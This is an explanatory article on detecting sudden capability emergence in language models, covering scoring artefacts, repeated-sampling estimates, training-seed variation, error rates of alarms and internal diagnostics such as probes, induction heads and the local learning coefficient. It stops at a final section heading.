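# Detecting the emergence of AI capabilities with several kinds of evidence

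## What is capability emergence, and what must a detector decide?

Capability emergence occurs when an AI model gains an ability that earlier, smaller or less trained models lacked, faster than their results suggested it would. Most research on it concerns large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The loss, a measure of prediction error, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Particular skills improve less smoothly. Several models in a series may fail at a kind of arithmetic that the next larger model does well, with no obvious sign of the change in the earlier scores.

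An emergence detector checks results as they arrive and reports when a new ability departs from the trend in earlier results. Researchers have no standard detector.

### The definition of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against scale, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it. One of the paper's examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then sharply above chance at 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (13 billion parameters). In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came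 at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters).

Taken literally, the definition also covers an ability that grows slowly from nothing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper plainly intends both. The omission matters for a detector because two models are enough to show that an ability is absent at one size and present at another, but showing that it appeared suddenly takes more. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the often-cited accuracies for three-digit addition: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The second rise looks so much larger partly because that step multiplies the size by about thirteen, while the first only about doubles it. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy rose by about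 21 percentage points over the first step and 64 over the second, so the slope tripled. Without results for models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, nobody can tell whether accuracy jumped at a particular size or climbed steeply over the whole range.

The definition describes a curve without explaining its cause. Wei and colleagues wrote that they had few compelling explanations for the jumps, and they warned that all-or-nothing scoring may disguise gradual improvement, an objection that other researchers later developed much further. They also did not treat size as the only factor. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data or a different architecture may explain the difference.

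A flat curve can also mislead, because a larger model may still succeed. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without a redesign of either.

Even so, the definition has lasted. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still uses it and also describes the dispute about scoring.

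### Model size, training step and release date

In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) asks anyone who claims emergence to specify the sequence of models, the distribution of tasks and the scoring function. In slightly simplified notation, the ability is A(s) = E[m(M(s), x, y)], where M(s) is the model at position s in the sequence, x is a question, y is its correct answer, m is a score between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the tasks. The position s may be a model's size, a step in its training or, for comparisons between products, a release date. The evidence available to a detector differs greatly among these cases.

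The 2022 definition uses model size, or the compute that goes with it, as its axis. Each point on that axis is a separate training run. Large runs are expensive, so a curve usually has a handful of points with one run at each, and it mixes the effect of size with random variation between runs. Berti and colleagues describe experiments that trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size. Near the size where the ability emerged, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. A line drawn through one run per size could show a sharp jump or a gradual rise, depending on which group each run fell into. The developer can inspect the internals of all these models, and outsiders can too if the developer publishes the parameters.

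A single training run can be measured at far more points. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training, and the Pythia family of open models has 154 of them per run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size (a seed fixes the random choices of a run). For a simple repetition task, they found the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the model first gave the right next token. They could then compare the network before and after the change, including its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. From step 1,000 onward the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that takes fewer steps than that looks instantaneous.

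Their results also connect the two axes, model size and training time. The ability appeared at different steps under different seeds, earlier on average in larger models, and never appeared in some small models. Someone who looks only at finished models will therefore see some small ones fail and the larger ones succeed, and will infer that the ability jumps with model size, when the jump happens during training and some small models never reached it.

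Release dates give the weakest evidence. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that covers models from many companies and, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Only 13 reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) set a new record on it between September 2024 and June 2026. The latest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 0.8 points above the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but the 90% interval around each score is about six points wide. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the internals of such models, and figures for their training compute are scarce. Size, data, training method and tools may all change from one release to the next. A break in this series, such as a change in the pace of frontier progress, is therefore evidence about the industry's output but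 only weak evidence about what happened inside any one network.

### Usable, off course or reorganised

Someone who asks whether a capability has emerged may want to know whether it is usable now, whether progress departed from its earlier trend, or whether the model changed internally.

How useful or dangerous a model is depends on the level it has reached, not on whether it got there gradually or suddenly. CSET argues that all-or-nothing scores are often more practical, because a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all. A model may also fail a test only because the tester used the wrong prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, can raise its mathematics scores with no further training. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that on grade-school problems,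 the technique did worse than direct answers for models trained with less than about 10²² operations, and substantially better for models trained with more.

Claiming a break in progress requires earlier results for comparison and a null model, which describes what unbroken progress would have looked like. The change is a regime shift when no single smooth curve explains how the score depends on model size, training step or date. A model can go through a regime shift and remain useless, for instance if its accuracy suddenly rises to 15% after a long time at 2%. A capability can also become useful without a regime shift.

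In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would reserve the word emergence for successful performance together with new, coarser representations inside the network. Their model is physics, where a few bulk quantities such as pressure describe a fluid without reference to its individual molecules. Under this definition, emergence need not be abrupt, and a jump on a benchmark does not establish it. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and find that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested against it. The standard is too strict for a developer worried about a dangerous skill, since the skill is just as harmful whether or not anyone can describe its mechanism compactly. But Krakauer and colleagues are right that a score alone cannot establish what changed inside the network.

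The answers can differ for a single model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined public checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. One component of the known mechanism is an attention head that attends to the previous token. After 1 billion tokens of training, this head had formed, with a score of 0.22 against a threshold of 0.10. The ability was still absent, so a user would have noticed no change. It passed its own threshold only at the checkpoint for 21 billion tokens.

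A detector can use three kinds of signal. A thresholded metric, such as exact match or pass rate, counts each answer as right or wrong. A smooth metric, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, changes with small shifts in the model's output probabilities. A representation diagnostic measures the network's activations, its circuits or how its loss responds to small changes in the parameters, without relying on its answers. Thresholded metrics give the most direct evidence of whether a capability is usable, smooth metrics help track progress, and diagnostics provide evidence of internal change. For a closed commercial model, outsiders may have access only to thresholded metrics.

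### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 yes-or-no questions, and it answers 60 correctly. The null hypothesis, which the tester would like to rule out, is that the model is guessing and gets each question right with probability one half. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true, and here it is 2.8%. This differs from the probability that the model is guessing, which also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the model had the ability.

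A tester who will let at most 5% of guessing models pass must require 59 correct answers. About 4.4% of guessing models reach that mark, and each of them is a false positive. A model that has the ability but scores below 59 is a false negative. Power is the probability that the test detects an ability the model has. The power of this test is about 62% for a model whose true accuracy is 60%, but only about 24% for one at 55%. With 1,000 questions and the same 5% limit, the pass mark is 527 and the power for the model at 55% rises to about 93%.

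Both errors can occur in practice. With several worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored about 55% on the development questions of Word in Context, but Wei and colleagues note that this small edge over chance did not hold on the separate test set. The opposite risk appears in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where one of four measures of progress showed no acceleration. That measure had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, which limited its power to detect a break in the trend, so its result is weak evidence that no break occurred.

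Detecting emergence also requires more than ruling out guessing. A model with 60% accuracy may beat chance and still score exactly what the trend across earlier models predicted. The null hypothesis for a regime shift therefore has to be that trend, which is much harder to specify than chance because ordinary progress can follow many different curves, while guessing on a yes-or-no test gives a single distribution of scores.

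When a developer relies on the alarm, a false positive wastes time and computing power, because staff halt a run, repeat evaluations or hold back a release over an event that did not occur. It also reduces staff's trust in the alarm. If 10 of 1,000 checkpoints have really improved to 60% accuracy and the rest perform at chance, the 100-question test catches about six of the ten and raises about 44 false alarms. Staff who find that seven in eight alarms are false will stop acting on them.

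A missed alarm can do far more harm than a false one. CSET's example of a dangerous jump is a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. A developer who missed it might carry on training, or release the model, with safeguards meant for a weaker system. An alarm that comes after the jump is little better, and Howe's scoring gives it no credit.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, which may not appear until conditions change. In Howe's experiments on small networks that classify handwritten digits, a forecaster tuned to keep false alarms at or below 5% gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps on runs like those it had learned from. When Howe altered the training recipe, the warning time fell sharply because the features that had prevented false alarms no longer tracked the ability. The right balance depends on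 the ability. Missing an improvement in three-digit addition harms nobody, but a developer may reasonably accept many unnecessary checks to avoid missing an improvement in software exploitation.

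## Can the choice of score create or hide a jump?

The choice of score can create or hide a jump. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned Wei and colleagues' warning about all-or-nothing scoring into a mathematical argument and tested it. They argue that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of score, while the models' underlying error rate falls steadily. Tests with too few questions exaggerate these jumps, because models that succeed only occasionally can score zero.

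### How steady progress becomes a steep curve

Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, following the power law loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Now suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that the tester uses exact match, which awards a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

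| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

An extra percentage point of per-token accuracy, p, adds about 0.4 points to exact match when p is near 0.70 and about six points when p is near 0.95. A chart of exact match would therefore stay low and then climb steeply, even though p did not change abruptly.

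The scoring rule can add only so much steepness. Under the power law, exact match equals exp(−L × loss), so a longer answer delays the rise without changing its shape on a logarithmic size axis. If the loss halves between two neighbouring models, exact match can rise by at most 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%, however long the answer is. A larger rise requires the loss to fall by more than half.

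Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. If a model's errors cluster in the same few answers, exact match will be higher than p^L. For ten-token answers at p = 0.90, it could reach 90% instead of 35% if all the wrong tokens fell in a tenth of the answers. Uneven difficulty within an answer lowers exact match. If a model gets nine tokens right 99% of the time and the tenth only 9% of the time, its average is still 90%, but exact match is about 8%. A tester can avoid the assumption by measuring the probability the model gives each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. The product of those probabilities is the chance that the model, sampling from its full distribution, produces exactly that answer.

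To test the argument, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact match showed a jump when the answer had four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

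They then looked at BIG-Bench, where more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores. These were exact match and multiple choice grade, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This suggests that the choice of score matters, though the evidence would be weaker if most BIG-Bench results used those two scores anyway. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly with network size. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

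These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way, and the paper explicitly allows for real ones. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, that users care about exact match and that switching to another score does not explain why exact match itself rose sharply. The p^L formula can explain that rise, but only if the smooth score stayed on its trend and the trend implies a rise as large as the one observed.

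### What smooth scores measure and miss

Thresholded metrics change only when an answer goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Three smooth metrics are common in this debate, and each misses a different kind of change.

The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives each correct token, given the tokens before it. It is zero when the model is certain of the answer and falls as the answer becomes less likely, so it can rise long before the model gets anything right. But it ignores other acceptable answers, which matters for tasks such as programming, where many solutions pass. On multiple-choice questions, it also ignores the wrong options. If the probability of the correct option rises from 2% to 4% while that of a wrong one rises from 3% to 9%, the log-probability improves although the model has moved further from choosing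 correctly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which right and wrong options both became more likely for most of training and diverged only near the end.

The Brier score does take the wrong options into account. For each option, the tester squares the difference between the model's probability and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, and adds up the results. A lower score is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75. One that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread. Du and colleagues point out that neither model has learned anything about the questions, yet switching from always choosing A to spreading the probability evenly halves the score. The Brier score can also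 hide knowledge. A model that is always certain and right half the time scores 1.0, which is worse than the even guesser, although it knows far more.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reported that LaMDA's jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that only the largest LaMDA model beat the score for random guessing on those tasks, which would leave the jump in place. Their reply depends on a guess about how the original scores were normalised.

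Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's output into the correct answer. Its average falls roughly in line with the per-token error rate, which is why it smooths out the arithmetic curves. But the partial credit may be worthless. If the correct sum is 2000 and each digit is a token, the answer 9000 is one edit away while 1999 is four edits away. The distance for a single answer is always a whole number, so only an average over many answers can change gradually.

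A smooth score may still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question's score through the steps from log-probability to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers divided the probability of the correct option by the total for all the available options. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The wrong options weaken the correlation because their probabilities also change with scale, so anyone forecasting multiple-choice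 accuracy has to forecast those probabilities too.

### Progress too small for the test to register

A test of 200 questions cannot record a pass rate between zero and 0.5%. A model with a true pass rate of 0.1% will fail all 200 questions with probability 0.999^200, or 82%. Suppose four successive models have true pass rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, a steady tenfold gain each time. On average, they would pass 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20 questions, so a typical published curve would show 0%, 0%, 1% and 10%. The tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the second model.

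Writing thousands of new questions is expensive. Hu and colleagues instead asked the model the same questions many times, using a method they call PassUntil. The tester samples and checks answers one at a time until the model has passed r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 attempts on questions the model almost never passed. In a pilot with four small open models, most questions on two BIG-Bench tasks could be passed with enough attempts.

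PassUntil samples answers until r of them pass. If that takes K samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the pass rate is r/K, but a lucky early success can make this far too high. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.7%. With r = 2, it still averages about twice the true rate. A detector should instead use the standard correction, (r − 1)/(K − 1), which removes this bias for r of 2 or more. PassUntil also needs tasks that a model cannot pass by guessing. On a question with four options, random guessing passes a quarter of the time, which hides small improvements.

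These measurements let Hu and colleagues ask what curve the pass rate follows. If the loss on every answer token falls towards zero as a power law with the same exponent, the pass rate is exp(−cN^(−α)), with α now written as a positive number. Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log(pass rate)) = log c − α log N,

which is a straight line when plotted against log N. The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the curve on models up to 1.5 billion, and predicted the largest one. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. That was their best result. The same approach, which fits each question separately, missed by 1.7% of the true value on questions about dates, by about 3% on HumanEval in the second series, and by 19% on a task of naming films from emoji. The predictions also reached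 only to a model 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit. Still, the film task is a standard example of an emergent ability, and its pass rate followed the line from the smallest models up.

Hu and colleagues tested eight other tasks, in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, the pass rate improved faster and faster relative to the line as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 of their attempts, which left gaps in the curve. Multi-step reasoning cannot account for the acceleration. They prove that if each step follows its own scaling law, progress on the whole task slows down relative to the line, because the hardest step eventually limits it.

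The researchers suggest instead that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which improves faster with model size and eventually takes over. A curve based on this idea fit their data, but they call their check of the explanation superficial, and each task had only 20 questions. Even so, this acceleration is the kind of evidence to look for when detecting emergence, because it remains when repeated sampling makes the score fine enough to show small improvements.

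### Jumps that remain under a smooth score

Du and colleagues plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese datasets, and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. These four were MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

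The researchers then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The tipping point remained with both. Before that point, the Brier score improved but stayed worse than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

This is good evidence that thresholded scoring does not explain the bend on the two exam benchmarks. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, where the researchers used only exact match, which can create a bend by itself. The bend is also a change of slope rather than a jump, since performance climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. It may still be a regime shift. The 2.2 value does not carry over to other model families, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it.

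A flat average score can also hide changes in performance. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups the questions in six datasets by difficulty and scores each group with a version of the Brier score. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then improved. On the easiest questions, it improved, dipped, and then rose steadily. When opposite trends like these cancel out, the average stays flat until both groups improve together. Zhao's monograph therefore recommends that, before claiming emergence, researchers examine easy and hard questions separately, vary the prompts, and remove the worked examples, since a model may succeed because of them.

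Smooth scores can also jump within a single training run. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct next token, which stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. They used one question per task, so averaging over questions cannot have blurred or created the jump. But a rise from 0.001% to 1% also looks flat on a graph that runs to 100%. Plotting the log-probability would be a fairer test of whether the probability was already changing before the jump.

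In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

### Why one run per size can look like a threshold

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) reported the experiments with 200 to 250 networks per size that Berti and colleagues describe, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Their explanation differs from both sides of the debate. They argue that each trained model either has the ability or lacks it, and that the probability of a training run succeeding changes gradually with size.

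Their first experiments trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, counting from one number to another (250 seeds at each size) and addition (200 seeds). In both, the test problems were longer than any in training. For example, the addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that failed and another of runs that largely succeeded. With the same training data and settings, some seeds gave a smooth curve as size increased and others gave a sudden jump. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average over all seeds rose more gradually.

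The researchers checked whether exact match had created the clusters. They took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over answers. As with exact match, one bad token is enough to give an answer a bad score, but this score varies continuously instead of jumping between 0 and 1. The addition runs still fell into two clusters.

They found the same pattern in a larger language model. Training one from scratch 80 times is too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times per mixture. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored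 25% or more. Above 20%, all runs performed at around chance or better. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10%.

The loss on the MMLU answers was also bimodal in the 10% mixture. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak, gave p < 0.001. Among the runs with 5% MMLU questions, the loss formed clusters that were not visible in accuracy. The ordinary training loss of the 80 runs had one smooth peak, so the split was specific to the task.

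In a third set of experiments, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 80 small models per setting to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. In one mixture of training data, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different results. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the cruder rule. The clusters again appeared in the loss.

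With only one run per size, this can look like a threshold. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 2%, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs rises in equal steps, from 11% to 28%, 46%, 64% and 81%. But a developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean break, with failures up to some size and successes at every larger size. Another developer using the same recipe may well see the break at a different size, and neither would have any reason to suspect that its location was due to chance.

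Some thresholds may still reflect a model's capacity rather than chance. In the addition task, no two-layer model succeeded but some three-layer models did, and the researchers interpret this abrupt change as marking the minimum capacity for the skill. Most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes. The evidence is limited because the networks trained from scratch were tiny, and resetting two layers of a trained model introduces less variation than retraining the whole model. Nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times, so it is unknown how often its abilities would depend on the seed.

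### Predicting the thresholded curve from the smooth one

A detector therefore needs to check whether the smooth score already accounts for the observed jump. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence in Language Models* (2026) gives the core of such a check. The tester scores a benchmark both ways, fits the smooth curve on the models before the jump, predicts the size at which the thresholded score should rise, and compares this with the size at which it did. With the precautions above, the procedure is as follows:

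1. For the models before the suspected jump, measure a smooth score on every question. This can be the log-probability or a pass rate from repeated sampling. For multiple-choice questions, record the probability of every option.
2. Using only those models, fit how the score depends on size or training step.
3. Extend the fit to the later models and convert each question's predicted score into a predicted pass rate. Then average over the questions.
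4. Compare the observed thresholded score with that average.

In the third step, the order of converting and averaging affects the result. Suppose that answers are ten tokens long, and that per-token accuracy is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.50 on the other half. Converting each half separately and then averaging gives an exact-match score of 45%. Averaging first gives a per-token accuracy of 0.745, which converts to only 5%. A tester who averaged first would find a false jump of 40 points.

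The check can change a conclusion substantially, as GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show. Accuracy rose from 1% to 8% to 80% across three model sizes. Accuracy can stand in for the smooth score here because all three models scored above zero. On Hu and colleagues' double-logarithmic scale, a straight line through the first two results predicts 72% for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. If the published accuracies were rounded to whole numbers, the prediction could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%, which includes the observed 80%.

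These three results therefore give no evidence of a break, but they don't rule one out either, because a line fits any two points perfectly, whether or not a line is the right shape. The scoring rule also doesn't explain all the steepness. If the formula holds, the loss on these answers fell about elevenfold while the model grew about thirteenfold, which is a very fast improvement even if it was steady.

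When the observed accuracy exceeds the prediction, the tester should repeat the conversion using the smooth score measured on the later model. If that score has also left its earlier trend, and converting it reproduces the observed accuracy, the jump comes from a change in the model's probabilities, not from the scoring rule. If the smooth score is still on trend but accuracy is higher than it implies, the conversion is probably wrong. The model may have begun to give correct answers in a form that the log-probability does not cover, or the method of choosing its output may have changed.

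A break in the smooth score may still come from chance in a single training run. If the tester can train with several seeds, the prediction should cover both the share of runs that succeed and the score of the successful ones. A handful of runs may not be enough. If 20% of runs succeed at a given size, all five runs in a set of five will fail 33% of the time. With only one run per size, the tester can show that this model departed from the trend, but not that its size was the reason. The tester also needs error bars on both the prediction and the observation to judge whether the gap between them is more than noise.

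## What can a model's internal representations add?

Measurements of a network's internals can help confirm that a jump in a score reflects a real change in the model, and some change before the score does. Several are less reliable as early warnings than their published lead times (the training time between the warning and the ability) suggest, because the same internal change also occurs in training runs where the ability never appears.

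The best case for looking inside a model comes from grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for thousands of steps, and then learns to answer those too. Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network does modular addition, in which the result wraps round like the hours on a clock, and then looked for traces of the method in earlier checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuit had been growing gradually while test accuracy stayed flat. But Nanda and colleagues could look for it only because they already knew the finished method. Most diagnostics don't require that knowledge because they measure something more general, but this also makes them less specific.

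### Effective rank

At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers, its activations. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and effective rank estimates how many of those dimensions the points really use. The tester runs a set of questions through the model, stacks the activations into a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the points extend along a series of perpendicular directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, turn these into one number:

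RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

They also add a tiny constant to each pₖ so that the logarithm is always defined. For four singular values that add up to 8, the formula gives:

| Singular values | Share of the total | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 25% each | 4.0 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 3.4 |
| 7.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 96% and three of about 1% | 1.2 |

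The ordinary rank, which counts the singular values above zero, is 4 in every row.

Garrido and colleagues wanted to choose between training settings for image networks without using labelled data. Across 110 models, networks whose internal representations had a higher rank were usually more accurate than others trained by the same method. However, on a collection of car photographs, the best model from one method did not have the highest rank. They advise against using rank to compare networks trained by different methods.

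A fall in rank is ambiguous evidence of a new capability, because rank falls both when a network finds a compact solution and when it discards information it needs. Rank also depends on the questions used, since the representations of near-identical sums will usually spread over fewer directions than those of varied texts. A tester should therefore use the same questions at every checkpoint.

### Linear probes

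A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict the correct answer or some property of the input. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and the network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in an easily accessible form, though the model may not use it.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Barez and colleagues recommend Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs and trains a second probe to predict them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A probe with 90% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only five points, so most of its success may reflect its capacity to memorise. Another useful baseline is a probe on an untrained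 version of the same network.

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In amnesic probing, they remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers get worse. With activations h and probe direction w, the edited activations are h − (h·w / w·w)w. If the answers get worse, the model probably relied on that information, although the edit may have damaged something else too. If they stay the same, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

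### Previous-token and induction heads

Circuit scores measure whether a network contains a known mechanism. The best-studied mechanism continues a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, the model should predict C, and transformers commonly do this with two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position that holds C also records that B came before it. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position marked as following B and raises the probability of the token there, C.

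Researchers score an attention head by averaging the attention it gives to the right position. For a previous-token head, that is the token just before the current one, and for an induction head, it is the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. A head with no preference still scores above zero. If it spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens in a 64-token text, it gives the previous token about 6% on average, so the threshold has to be clearly higher.

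Olsson and colleagues compared induction heads with a measure of in-context learning, the model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier text. The measure was the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. According to Barez and colleagues, this difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the induction heads were forming. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

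Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models gained an ability that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is far stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed when the mechanism could form, and the timing of the ability changed too.

A circuit score can still mislead, because it shows where a head attends and the model may not depend on that head. In some controlled experiments, many heads also developed induction gradually and their contributions added up to a sharp change in behaviour, so a tester who watches one head may see no jump. The two heads may also form at different times. In Howe's OLMo-2 results, the previous-token head formed well before the ability. Forecasts based on that head can raise false alarms if the rest of the circuit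 fails to form. The most important limitation is that testers can only write a circuit score for a mechanism someone has already identified, which rules out most of the abilities that would worry a developer.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, describes the loss landscape, which is the loss viewed as a function of all the network's parameters. Around a trained network there is a region of other parameter settings that do almost as well. If V(ε) is the volume of the region whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε it shrinks roughly as

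V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the LLC. A low value means that many nearby settings work about equally well.

Suppose two models each have two parameters, x and y. The first has loss x² + y², so the settings with loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, and λ = 1. The second has loss x², which doesn't depend on y, so the settings with loss below ε fill a strip. The strip's area shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of ε, so λ = ½. The second model is effectively simpler, although it has as many parameters as the first.

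Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint, make many small, partly random changes to the parameters, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The result depends on the step size, on how strongly the procedure pulls the parameters back toward the checkpoint, and on the data used for the loss. The definition also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is usually not true partway through training.

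In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of small transformers. Changes in the LLC coincided with recognisable stages, including the formation of particular attention structures. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly matched these changes to known events after training, and that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition.

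### Six transformers and eight tasks

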